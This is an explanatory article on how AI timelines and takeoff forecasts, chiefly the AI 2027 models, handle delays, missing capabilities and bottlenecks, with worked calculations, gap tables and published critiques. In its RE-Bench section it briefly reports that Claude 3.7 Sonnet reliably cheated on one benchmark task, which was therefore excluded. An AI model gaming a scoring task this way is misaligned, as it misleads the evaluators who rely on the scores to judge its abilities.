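# How AI takeoff forecasts allow for unexpected delays, missing capabilities and bottlenecks

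## Where a delay can enter a forecast

A timelines forecast is a prediction of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a named level of ability, such as doing all of the programming at an AI company. A takeoff forecast is a prediction of how long AI will take to go from automating AI research to superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasters usually publish a spread of dates for each. The spread depends heavily on how they allow for problems such as a skill that AI turns out to lack, a shortage of chips, a war, or a difficulty nobody has thought of yet.

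Forecasts differ on when takeoff starts. In *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the research behind the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) start it when AI can do the work of the best programmers. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, starts it later, when AI matches the best human researchers. A delay between those two points therefore counts as a longer takeoff in the first forecast and as a later start to takeoff in the second.

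The same evidence can also affect the two forecasts differently. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concluded from new findings that full automation of AI research was much closer than he had thought. He changed his view less on whether progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. That acceleration depends on a feedback loop, any link of which could turn out to be weak: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI.

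### What forecasters measure

Forecasts in this field repeatedly use two milestones for automated programming. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder (SC) as AI that codes as well as an AI company's best engineer and 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for each of its human engineers on 5% of its computing power. The *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), which succeeded the AI 2027 models, uses a somewhat less demanding milestone, the automated coder (AC). This is AI good enough that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Neither milestone requires much research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results.

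To track progress towards such milestones, many forecasters use the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays professionals to do most of its software tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve relating an AI's chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50% or 80%. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works alone, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter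 for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Other measures concern how much AI helps the people building it. Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI help. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software research advances with AI help than without it. For example, if five weeks without AI yield as much progress as one week with it, the multiplier is 5. The multiplier is normally much smaller than the coding uplift because, as Kokotajlo and Lifland point out, researchers also wait for experiments to run and discuss what to try next.

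Effective compute combines hardware and software in one number. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training computation multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. If new methods train an equally capable model with a third of the computation, the same chips supply three times as much effective compute. But the gain may vary with the size of the training run. In one comparison that Epoch AI discusses, the advantage of a modern network design over an older one grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as the training run became 30 times larger. The AI Futures Project, which bases its forecasts on effective compute, has expressed growing doubt that one quantity of training compute can determine capability.

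### From uncertain inputs to a spread of dates

The method for turning guesses about durations into dates is older than AI forecasting. The US Government Accountability Office's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates* applies it to building a house, giving each job a shortest, likeliest and longest duration. Installing drywall, for example, takes 3, 4 or 6 days. A computer picks a random duration for each job from its range, calculates the finish date, and repeats this thousands of times. Without randomness, the schedule has the house finished on February 10, but only about 7% of the simulations finish by then. The expected date is February 25, and a builder who wants to be 70% sure of finishing on time should promise March 2.

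Some of the slippage comes from estimates whose ranges extend further on the late side than on the early side. Slippage also occurs when jobs run in parallel and must all finish before work can continue, because the slowest job determines the date.

An AI forecaster models quantities such as the growth of computing power or the time needed to acquire a missing skill. Each simulation run draws a random value for every uncertain input and produces a date, and thousands of runs give a distribution of dates. Forecasters commonly report the median, which is later than half of the dates, and an 80% interval, which stretches from the 10th to the 90th percentile. If the interval is 2028 to 2045, a tenth of the runs give a date before 2028 and a tenth give a date after 2045.

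A model that allows generously for delay can forecast too late a date. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* describes a simulation of a veterans' medical centre project in Las Vegas, with 20 risks drawn from interviews with people who knew the project. The schedule called for completion by August 29, 2011, and the simulation's median completion date was March 1, 2012. The government accepted the building on December 14, 2011, more than three months behind schedule but early enough to fall between the 5th and 10th percentiles of the simulated dates.

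### Lognormal delays

Forecasters often model the length of a delay with a lognormal distribution, a skewed distribution in which the logarithm of the length follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). It suits delays because a delay cannot be shorter than zero but has no upper limit, and because people tend to misjudge durations by a multiple, so a delay is about as likely to be half the expected length as double it.

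When a task is as likely to overrun by a given factor as to finish early by the same factor, its mean duration is longer than its median. *Why software projects take longer than you think* (Bernhardsson, 2019) gives the example of a task that is equally likely to take half a week, one week or two weeks. The median is one week, but the mean is 7/6 of a week, because the longest outcome is a week above the median and the shortest is only half a week below it. If the duration is lognormal and its logarithm has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the median is e^μ and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), so the gap widens quickly as uncertainty grows.

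Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% interval of 3 to 48 months for the delay caused by some difficulty, and the forecast models that delay as lognormal. The median is the geometric mean of the two bounds, √(3 × 48), or 12 months. The interval gives a σ of about 1.08, so the mean is about 21.5 months. In one simulation run in a hundred, the delay is more than twelve years.

The skew matters most when a forecaster adds up several delays, because means add and medians do not. Bernhardsson calculates that three independent tasks, each with a median of one week and a σ of 1, have a combined median of 3.98 weeks. If one of the three is much more uncertain than the others, it accounts for most of the combined mean. Bernhardsson also checked the idea against a single dataset of real software projects, in which the median project took exactly as long as its developers had estimated, but the average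 ratio of actual to estimated time was 1.81. The calculations for combined tasks assume that the tasks do not go wrong together.

### Four kinds of obstacle

A known missing skill is one that forecasters can name but AI does not yet have. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 write-up, Daniel Kokotajlo names two candidates, continual learning (continuing to learn while in use) and data efficiency (learning from few examples). He doubts that either is strictly necessary for automating AI research. Researchers overcome a missing skill through discovery or training, and AI may be able to help.

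A known bottleneck is a shortage of something people know they need. The usual examples are chips, energy, investment and recruits. Better ideas help only as far as they let researchers do more with what they have, and a new chip factory still takes a long time to build.

An unnamed difficulty is harder to argue about because the forecaster cannot describe it. The reason to allow for one is that similar projects have usually met problems nobody had listed. A forecaster who adds time for such problems is adding a residual gap, and can easily add it twice. GAO notes that when a construction manager gives six days as the worst case for drywall, the figure may already cover late materials, bad weather and some padding for "unknown unknowns". A separate allowance would count that padding again.

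Finally, outside disruptions such as a pandemic, a war over chip supplies or a law against large training runs could halt progress even if AI companies could easily solve every technical problem.

### Five places for a delay

Knowing what kind of obstacle might cause a delay isn't enough to decide how a model should represent it. Suppose an AI company needs 24 months to automate its coding. The remaining work to reach superintelligence would take people 60 months without AI help, but by then AI makes research ten times faster, so the work takes 6 months and superintelligence arrives in month 30.

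The simplest option is to add time to the path. If the AI lacks a skill, the forecaster adds the months needed to acquire it. The forecaster also has to specify whether these are calendar months or months of work at some reference pace, which take less calendar time when the pace picks up.

A forecaster can instead lower a growth rate, for example because investment cannot keep rising as fast as before. The resulting delay is longer when more work remains. If progress drops to half speed after month 12 of the invented project, the remaining 12 months of work before automated coding take 24, a delay of 12 months. If the slowdown had begun at the start, the delay would have been 24 months.

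A scarce input, or a step that AI cannot speed up, can also limit progress. This argument is known as Amdahl's law, after a rule about the speed of computers. The online discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* states that if 1% of the workload gets no help from AI, total progress can speed up at most 100-fold. It also acknowledges that an AI with excellent judgement could partly avoid this limit by choosing better experiments and so needing fewer of them. In the invented project, if AI cannot speed up 6 of the 60 months, the other 54 shrink to 5.4, and the takeoff nearly doubles from 6 months to 11.4.

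To allow for a disruption that may never happen, a forecast needs a probability that it occurs. Suppose a project would otherwise finish in month 30, but there is a 20% chance that a ban stops it for ten years. Four runs in five still end in month 30, so the median stays there and does not reflect the risk of a ban. The mean rises to month 54 and the 90th percentile to month 150.

The remaining option is to run the model and then shift its answer. The result is an all-things-considered forecast, the forecaster's final view after adjusting for what the model leaves out. Only this kind of shift can allow for mistakes in the model itself, such as a bug in the code or a wrong equation. Such a shift is also the hardest to check, because nothing in the model determines its size.

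### The same twelve months in three positions

The invented project now has one delay, an extra piece of work that takes 12 months without AI help. Its effect depends on when it occurs and whether AI can speed it up.

| Position of the 12-month delay | Coding automated | Superintelligence | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| Before the tenfold speed-up | Month 36 | Month 42 | 6 months |
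| After it, in work that AI can accelerate | Month 24 | Month 31.2 | 7.2 months |
| After it, in work that AI cannot accelerate | Month 24 | Month 42 | 18 months |

The accelerated delay adds about five weeks. A forecaster who expects a large speed-up can therefore include a seemingly generous allowance and barely change the result. The two delays that add a full year lead to the same final date, but they leave different amounts of time to react. In one, coding AI arrives a year late and superintelligence follows six months later, while in the other, coding AI arrives on time and superintelligence follows a year and a half later.

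Real speed-ups build gradually, and so far they are well short of tenfold. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts an 11-week METR investigation inside Anthropic. METR's best guess was that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. At double speed, 12 months of work that AI can accelerate still takes six months.

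Davidson argues that a gain of roughly this size, achieved through extra labour without running short of computing power, rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. He still thinks a shortage could slow progress later. Evidence from a twofold speed-up therefore cannot show whether a delay at a tenfold speed-up would last five weeks or a year.

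## The AI 2027 timelines model: a list of gaps and an allowance for the unknown

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic published two models of when the first superhuman coder would arrive. One extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches a chosen task length. Lifland puts more weight on the other, called "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI masters a particular test of research engineering, then adds a number of months for each gap remaining between that AI and a superhuman coder. The last gap covers everything the forecasters could not name. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put its own numbers into the same model, so there are three estimates for this last gap. All three leave out catastrophes, government slowdowns and major supply-chain disruptions.

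### The starting date

RE-Bench, a benchmark from METR, has seven tasks like those engineers do at AI companies, such as making a low-level program run faster or training a small language model to answer questions. A scoring function shows the person or AI how good the current solution is. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the tasks. They dropped one because AI could too easily succeed at it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best-scoring model at the time, reliably cheated on it. On the other five, people's median score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best.

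The forecasters count the benchmark as saturated when an AI averages a score of 1.5 without costing more than a human would. They estimate that the best human expert would score about 1.5 in eight hours. To estimate when an AI would reach that score, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores, assuming a ceiling of around 2, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026. They then used their judgement to choose the dates for the simulation. Lifland and FutureSearch chose an 80% interval from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic chose one from August 2025 to November 2026.

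### Seven gaps in a fixed order

An AI at that level could do self-contained jobs involving a few hundred lines of code, with a score available at any moment. Programmers at an AI company work with vaguer instructions and far more code. Lifland and Jurkovic turned these differences into a series of milestones, each adding a requirement to the one before. The first is to complete month-long projects with 80% reliability, given clear instructions, ready-made tests and up to 10,000 lines to change. Next, the AI must work in codebases of more than 500,000 lines. Then it must manage without the tests and with only a vague description of the goal, then work across several interacting projects, and then work on the company's own projects. It must then meet the requirements for 30-fold speed and 30 copies per engineer. The final milestone is the superhuman coder itself, and the residual gap is the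 time between meeting all the earlier requirements and reaching it.

Each milestone is strictly harder than the last, so AI has to reach them in order and the forecasters can add up the times between them. AI may well improve at everything at once, so each gap measures only the extra time needed after the previous milestone. For example, Lifland allowed just 1.4 months for AI to learn to handle several projects, because an AI that had reached the previous milestone would already have most of the skill.

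The table gives each median in months of AI progress at the 2024 pace, with the 80% interval in brackets. FutureSearch's figures combine the views of two forecasters.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks (time horizon) | 18 [2, 144] | 16 [1, 125] | 12.7 [1.7, 48] |
| Large codebases | 3 [0.5, 18] | 3 [0.5, 18] | 11 [2.4, 33.9] |
| Working without feedback | 6 [0.8, 45] | 3 [0.5, 18] | 18.3 [1.7, 58] |
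| Several projects at once | 1.4 [0.5, 4] | 1.2 [0.5, 3] | 2 [0.7, 5.3] |
| Specialist skills | 1.7 [0.5, 6] | 0.4 [0.1, 2] | 2.4 [0.5, 4.7] |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 [1, 48] | 6 [1, 36] | 13.5 [4.5, 36] |
| Anything else (residual gap) | 5.5 [1, 30] | 3 [0.5, 18] | 14.7 [2, 58.8] |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |
| Residual gap as a share of that sum | 13% | 9% | 20% |

Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation calculates the first row from a trend. Lifland expected an AI that saturates RE-Bench to have an 80% time horizon of about 2.7 hours, and the first milestone to require one of about 90 hours. The increase is about five doublings, which would take 15 months at his median of three months each, close to the simulated 18. The durations in the other rows are direct estimates.

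### Why FutureSearch's gaps are longer

FutureSearch's medians add up to 32 months more than Lifland's, even though FutureSearch accepted his dates for RE-Bench and expected AI to master long tasks sooner. Its medians for the later gaps are longer, by 12 months for work without feedback, 9 for the residual gap, 8 for large codebases and nearly 7 for cost and speed.

Schwarz, one of the FutureSearch forecasters, describes feedback as the biggest point of dispute. AI companies train their systems on signals such as human ratings and automatic tests, and much real work offers neither. In the original RE-Bench study, AI agents consulted the scoring function 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Schwarz also argues that if a software task takes people six months, building an AI to do it can hardly take much less time, because researchers would need about that long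 to produce good examples or check the AI's attempts. That argument supports a wait of roughly six months, which is Lifland's median. To expect a wait of 18 months, one must also believe that skill on shorter, checkable tasks carries over poorly.

Lifland thought it would carry over fairly well, since a long project already contains many steps with poor feedback. He guessed that making up for the loss of repeated, scored attempts would take 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by a guess of 2 to 10 because that loss was only part of the difficulty, then kept a guessed 10% to 50% of the result because the earlier milestones would already have covered most of the distance. He had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, combine the ranges, and adopted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months. But if each range is the 80% interval of an independent lognormal, the product's 80% interval is about 0.7 to 27 months, with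 a median of 4.2. Jurkovic reasoned that the whole difficulty would take 12 to 24 months to overcome, and that AI would already have overcome about half of it by then. That leaves 6 to 12 months, but Jurkovic's published median is 3, partly because practice on easily checked tasks might generalise.

For large codebases, Lifland assumed that the number of lines an AI can handle doubles regularly, like the time horizon. FutureSearch thought a 20,000-line change in a 500,000-line codebase was a different kind of task, too far from existing data for the trend to be reliable. If AI companies had to create artificial examples of good changes on that scale, getting the method to work could take a long time. FutureSearch also noted that an AI might need to understand a million lines to make the right change.

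The dispute about cost and speed is closer to being measurable. Lifland relied on Epoch AI's finding that the price of a given level of performance had been falling about 50-fold a year, and on an even faster fall on RE-Bench. FutureSearch expected the fall to slow to about tenfold a year. In December 2025, Lifland added a note to the forecast saying that he had combined speed and cost wrongly. The corrected method gives 0.7 years from the RE-Bench data and 1.9 years from Epoch AI's, or roughly 9 to 22 months. That range includes FutureSearch's estimate of 13.5 months but not Lifland's own 6.9.

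*Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay, 2025) describes a broader concern behind FutureSearch's estimates: experiments can take weeks or months, and engineers rely on a great deal of knowledge about their organisation and colleagues. None of the seven rows deals directly with experiment time, which matters less for a superhuman coder, whose job is to implement experiments, than for the research that follows.

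### What the residual gap stands for

Lifland and Jurkovic explain the residual gap only as an allowance for "unknown unknowns" and show no calculation for it. Jurkovic estimates 3 months, with an interval of 0.5 to 18 months, the same figures as for the gaps covering large codebases and work without feedback. Lifland estimates 5.5 months, a little less than he allows for the feedback gap.

FutureSearch's written rationale for this entry is word for word the same as the one for work without feedback. It covers the importance of planning, the agents' heavy use of the scoring function, and the need to remember what different colleagues want. The repetition may be a copying error. If FutureSearch did mean it, a single worry accounts for both the 18.3 and the 14.7 months, which together make up 44% of the total.

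Schwarz offers a different explanation, suggesting that the most likely unforeseen difficulty is communication between agents. Even on one well-defined project, a team of agents has to decide which approach to try first, divide up the work and fit the pieces back together. This is plausible, but a forecaster who can describe a difficulty could give it its own row and reduce the gap left for unknown ones. Communication between agents also overlaps with the row for several projects at once, to which FutureSearch gave only two months.

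The three residual gaps differ almost fivefold in months, but much less as a share of each forecaster's named gaps. Excluding the time-horizon row, that share is 29% for Lifland, 22% for Jurkovic and 31% for FutureSearch. The forecasters who expected the listed problems to be hard also expected the missing ones to be hard, so their residual gaps provide little independent evidence about how much such a list leaves out.

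The case for a generous allowance is that people are poor at listing what a job requires. AI has mastered many tests that once seemed to demand general intelligence, and each time the job turned out to require something else as well. But RE-Bench is much closer to the job in question than chess or a school exam, so there should be fewer requirements left to discover.

The estimates for the named gaps may already include some allowance for surprises. For cost and speed, Lifland first estimated 0.2 to 3 years, then widened the interval "for good measure" to 0.1 to 4 years, which became 1 to 48 months in the model. Widening an interval allows for longer delays but does not necessarily make the central forecast later. Here it raised the mean from about 16 months to 22 but lowered the median from about 9 months to 7, because the median is the geometric mean of the two bounds.

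### Adding up uncertain gaps

Lifland's residual gap has a median of 5.5 months and a mean of about 13. Its 80% interval of 1 to 30 months implies a σ of ln(30)/2.563, or about 1.33, where 2.563 is the width of the central 80% of a bell curve in standard deviations. The mean is then 5.5 × e^(σ²/2). In 1% of simulation runs, the residual gap alone exceeds ten years at the 2024 pace. By the same calculation, Jurkovic's median of 3 months corresponds to a mean of 8.

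FutureSearch's entry doesn't fit the formula, because the geometric mean of 2 and 58.8 months is 10.8 months, and the table gives 14.7. Lifland and Jurkovic say they built each lognormal from its 80% interval. If they did the same here, the simulation used a residual gap for FutureSearch about a quarter smaller than the one in the table.

The sums in the table are useful for comparing the rows, but they are not the median length of the whole path, because the medians of skewed delays do not add up to the median of the total delay. For Lifland's six gaps after the time-horizon row, the medians add up to 24.5 months and the means to about 68 months.

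The median of the total lies between those figures, and where it lies depends on whether long delays tend to occur together. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that they do, because whatever makes one ability hard to achieve probably makes the others hard too. For each run, the simulation draws one number per gap from a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.7 between any two. It then converts each number into the delay at the same percentile of that gap's distribution, so a run with a long delay for codebases will usually have a long delay for feedback as well.

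Lifland and Jurkovic chose the correlation of 0.7 between the gaps by judgement. A higher correlation lowers the median total. It also makes extreme totals more common, because a very long delay in one gap more often coincides with long delays in the rest. At 0.7, the median is about 30 months. With perfect correlation, all six gaps would be at the same percentile in every run and the median would be 24.5 months. With no correlation, it would be above 30. The mean is 68 months whatever the correlation.

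### From 2024 months to calendar months

The total is an amount of progress, and AI shortens the time needed to make it. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that computing power and better algorithms each contributed half of AI progress in 2024, and that AI speeds up only the algorithms. Lifland's median estimate is that algorithmic progress will be 8.5 times as fast as without AI by the time the superhuman coder arrives, and Jurkovic's is 5.5 times. Averaging Lifland's 8.5 with 1 for computing power makes overall progress 4.75 times as fast.

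In between, the multiplier rises with the fraction of the total gap that AI has crossed. Lifland meant the part above 1 to grow exponentially. If the multiplier starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, that part grows from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway across the gap, it should be the geometric mean of those two numbers, 0.87, which gives a multiplier of 1.87. The published code instead used the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. The error greatly overstated how much AI helps in the middle of the gap.

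titotal (2025), a physicist writing under a pseudonym, examined the model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Running the speed-up rule backwards gave a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI tools had been slowing researchers down. The forecasters confirmed that this was a bug in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. In the simpler time-horizon model, which used the same rule, correcting it made the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later.

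A rough calculation shows a similar effect in the gaps model. It starts with Lifland's 42.5 months, raises the multiplier from 1.1 to 8.5, and ignores any change in the growth of computing power. The faulty rule shortens the path to about 22 calendar months, and the intended rule shortens it to about 28.

The multiplier depends on the fraction of the path completed, so a longer list postpones the speed-up for every item on it. By the same calculation, each month on the list adds about 0.65 calendar months under the intended rule, wherever it comes in the order. Lifland's residual gap of 5.5 months delays the superhuman coder by about three and a half months. With the same multipliers, FutureSearch's residual gap would delay it by nine and a half months.

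The assumption that AI will speed up research affects the forecast much more than doubling the residual gap would. When titotal compared Lifland's original simulation with and without that speed-up, the median forecast was four years later without it.

Lifland and Jurkovic halved the growth of computing power from 2029 because they doubted that investment could keep rising at the same rate without a superhuman coder. They also slowed the human contribution to research from about 2028, when they expected the research workforce to grow more slowly. Only simulation runs with long gaps last until then, so these changes mostly delay dates that were already late. Finally, they subtracted a median of 1.2 months because companies have better models internally than the ones they have released.

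With all of this included, the original medians were December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and January 2032 for FutureSearch. Lifland's 80% interval ran from December 2025 to beyond 2050. His most likely year was 2027, well before his median, as expected when a model adds up skewed delays.

### Objections to the model

titotal had less to say about the gaps than about the rest of the model, but raised a basic objection to them. They are guesses about a technology that does not exist yet, so nobody has a good way to validate them. Lifland and Jurkovic had defined the milestones so that someone could eventually test them, but they acknowledged that suitable benchmarks did not exist. The residual gap is harder still to check. It ends when the superhuman coder arrives, and before then nobody can tell how much of it remains.

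The forecasters did not dispute the lack of data. In its response, the AI Futures Project argued that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines, and that a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. It said that if the forecasters left out every factor without good data, they would still have to adjust for those factors by feel, which readers would find harder to examine. titotal's answer is that extra parts make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate, and that people should prefer plans that work under a very wide range of outcomes. Both positions are compatible with publishing the table of gaps, but they differ on how much confidence the dates deserve. The table supports titotal on that point, because three forecasters using the same method got sums from 33 to 75 months.

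titotal also found an inconsistency in Lifland's gap for large codebases. Lifland reasoned that AI needed two more doublings in the amount of code it could handle, at three months each, and then halved the six months to three. But three months was already his median doubling time at the start of the path, when RE-Bench is saturated. In a large share of the simulation runs, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal counted eight doublings before the codebase gap begins, which would cut the doubling time to about 1.2 months. Going from 2.5 hours to a working month of 160 hours actually takes six doublings, which leaves 1.6 months.

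The AI Futures Project conceded that the objection "might be true", but it makes little practical difference. In Lifland's calculation, a doubling time of 1.6 months reduces the gap from 3 months to 1.6, out of a total of 42.5 months. The correction also makes the forecast earlier, so it doesn't support the view that the dates are too early.

A bigger problem is that the accelerating curve limits how long a delay can be. If the first doubling takes three months, the median doubling time, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, even an infinite number of doublings takes only 30 months. The time-horizon gap in those runs therefore cannot exceed 30 months, however demanding the milestone is. titotal considered the curve arbitrary and showed that a different accelerating curve fitted METR's data just as well. One curve reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other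 reached a horizon of a few months.

The AI Futures Project replied that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling could never reach. It also said that its original 45% weight on acceleration had been too low. The infinite-horizon argument is a reason to expect acceleration at some point, but it does not show that each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before or that the acceleration has already begun.

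The benchmark part of the model was the easiest to criticise. titotal discovered that the simulation code never used the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. The forecasters had entered their own dates instead, and Jurkovic's most likely date, in the second half of 2025, was earlier than almost all the dates the fit produced. When titotal fitted the curve without choosing a ceiling in advance, it levelled off near the scores that AI had already reached. Lifland replied that such a low ceiling made no sense when the benchmark's reference solutions scored 1.0. He also defended adjusting the fitted date by judgement, because he thought the fit understated the uncertainty.

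titotal had at first accused the forecasters of leaving their chosen dates out of the write-up, then found them in a table and apologised. The remaining complaint was that readers would assume the curve determined the dates, and the forecasters added a clarification.

The AI Futures Project accepted almost entirely that the RE-Bench stage was unnecessary. METR's time-horizon data appeared after work on the model had begun, and with that data the simulation could have started from the present. Instead, it runs until RE-Bench is saturated, then starts again with a guessed time horizon and doubling time. The AI Futures Project said it had kept the stage largely for lack of time. It also played down the consequences, saying that the time-horizon part had little influence in this model. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where the time-horizon gap is the longest for both Lifland and Jurkovic,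 at 18 of 42.5 months and 16 of 32.6 months respectively.

### The revision of May 2025

Lifland had revised the model before titotal's critique appeared, in response to comments from another reader, Peter Johnson. His median moved from December 2028 to March 2030, and the upper end of his 80% interval moved to 2095. Lifland and Jurkovic list no new estimate for any of the six gaps after the time-horizon row. The largest change added eight months by treating diminishing returns better, so that each further gain in software required a doubling of total research effort. Slower growth in the research workforce added four months, and slower growth in computing power added two. Raising the share of progress that comes from software, which AI can speed up, took off three months.

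The revised version still contained the bug in the speed-up rule. In the simpler time-horizon model, the revision and the bug fix together moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, according to the AI Futures Project. Criticism of the code and equations moved the date by more than two years, though nobody had changed their mind about a missing skill.

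FutureSearch's forecast changed less, moving from 2032 to 2031 in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026). The AI Futures Project replaced its model in December 2025. The new model has no RE-Bench stage and uses a single optional gap instead of the itemised list. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) reports that the new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from AI along the way.

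## The AI 2027 takeoff model: missing research skills and the speed-up that shrinks them

The AI 2027 takeoff model begins where the timelines model ends, with the arrival of the superhuman coder, which Kokotajlo and Lifland assume happens in March 2027. Their median date for superintelligence is April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100. Their estimates imply that people without AI help would need more than a century to do the research in between. A skill that the coder lacks can therefore be one that people would need several years to develop without AI, yet delay superintelligence by only a few months.

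### Human-only time

Three gaps separate the coder from superintelligence. Crossing the first produces a superhuman AI researcher, which does the whole job of the company's best researcher, including choosing experiments, 30 times faster and with 30 times as many agents. Crossing the second produces a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the company's median researcher. Crossing the third produces superintelligence, which has a similar lead over the best professionals at every cognitive task.

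For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the human-only time, which is how long the company's existing researchers would need to cross the gap without using the new AI for their research. They assume the researchers keep their current chips, hire nobody, and use no more computation on a training run than the coder required. Kokotajlo and Lifland then estimate the progress multiplier at each end of the gap. A simulation raises the multiplier exponentially from the first value to the second and calculates how much calendar time the work takes.

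In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained why this division is valid. The multiplier compares AI and people working from the same starting point, and the human-only time already includes the growing difficulty of finding new ideas as research advances. That difficulty would make a multiplier measured at one stage misleading at another. Lifland said the method's biggest weakness is that it is hard to know how to ask anyone about human-only years. No company has built a superhuman coder and then continued its research without it, so there is no record to consult.

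The forecasters leave out growth in computing power, though that growth would make takeoff faster. They also use a single value for each multiplier instead of a range, so the wide interval around their final date reflects only their uncertainty about human-only time.

### What a superhuman coder might still lack

Kokotajlo and Lifland see a 15% chance that the coder is already a superhuman researcher, or very close to one, in which case the human-only time is zero. People are poor at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. A great scientist may also differ from a great engineer mainly in knowledge, rather than in general habits such as noticing when a plan isn't working.

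In another 55% of cases, the coder lacks research skills because it was never trained in them. Engineers would have to build new training environments, which are practice tasks with a way to score the results. An AI might have to replicate a paper, predict the result of an experiment before it runs, or use six-month-old data to guess which breakthroughs have happened since. If this training needs no more computing power than the coder's did (25%), the forecasters expect people to take 1 to 4 years to design, build and test the environments, with a median of 2. If it needs much more (30%), perhaps because teams of AI agents have to practise on very long projects, the company must first find algorithms that need less computing power. The forecasters allow 2 to 15 years for that, with a median of about 5.

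The remaining 30% covers an unsolved scientific problem. Researchers may need to learn from few examples in a way that programmers do not, and the coder's basic design may not allow it. Or research may be so much harder to score than code that existing training methods fail. The forecasters again allow 2 to 15 years. They reason that AI has overcome many similar barriers in years rather than decades, citing game-playing systems, which went from AlphaGo to the far more data-efficient EfficientZero in about a decade.

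The takeoff model has no residual gap, so this last case is its closest equivalent to an allowance for unforeseen difficulties. This allowance is narrower than the one in the timelines model because it covers a failure to learn research skills but not supply or organisational problems.

The forecasters merged the four cases into one distribution. It has a 15% chance of no delay, and otherwise a lognormal delay with a median of 4 years and an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years. The median fairly summarizes the three cases with a delay, but the upper end is a little low, since combining those cases directly gives a 90th percentile of about 12 years. Elsewhere in the forecast, they give the 90th percentile as 20 years and don't explain the difference.

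### How 3.4 years become four months

With the 15% chance of no delay included, the median human-only time for the first gap is about 3.4 years. The forecasters expect the superhuman coder to make AI software research 5 times as fast, and the superhuman researcher to make it 25 times as fast. At a constant fivefold speed-up, 3.4 years of work would take about eight months.

Because the multiplier rises as the work proceeds, the work takes half as long as it would at a constant multiplier of 5. When a fraction x of the work is complete, the multiplier is 5 × 5^x. The calendar time is therefore the human-only time multiplied by (1 − 1/5)/(5 × ln 5), almost exactly a tenth. The median human-only time of 3.4 years becomes 0.34 years, or about four months, and the forecasters report 0.3. FutureSearch's four forecasters expected a median of 0.55 years for the same gap. Their 90th percentile was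 2.1 years, compared with 0.95 for Kokotajlo and Lifland.

A smoothly rising multiplier makes sense if the AI acquires research skills one after another, as it might in new training environments. It makes less sense if a single missing scientific idea is holding back all of those skills, because the AI then remains a coder, and the multiplier stays near 5, until someone finds the idea. At that speed, work that would take humans alone five years takes one year instead of six months.

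Even the multiplier of 5 may be too high in that case. A superhuman coder is very useful for building training environments, but less useful for a problem that needs a new concept. The model uses the same multipliers in every case, so it probably shortens the least predictable delay too much.

### The later gaps

Humans working alone would need much longer to close the remaining gaps, but AI also speeds up that work much more. The overall speed-up in the table comes from applying the forecasters' rule, assuming the multiplier rises steadily between the two values shown.

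| Gap | Human-only years, median [80% interval] | Multiplier at start and end | Overall speed-up | Median calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to superhuman researcher | 15% chance of 0, otherwise 4 [1.5, 10] | 5 to 25 | 10 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 [2.3, 380] | 25 to 250 | 64 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 [2.4, 1,000,000] | 250 to 2,000 | 590 | 0.16 years |

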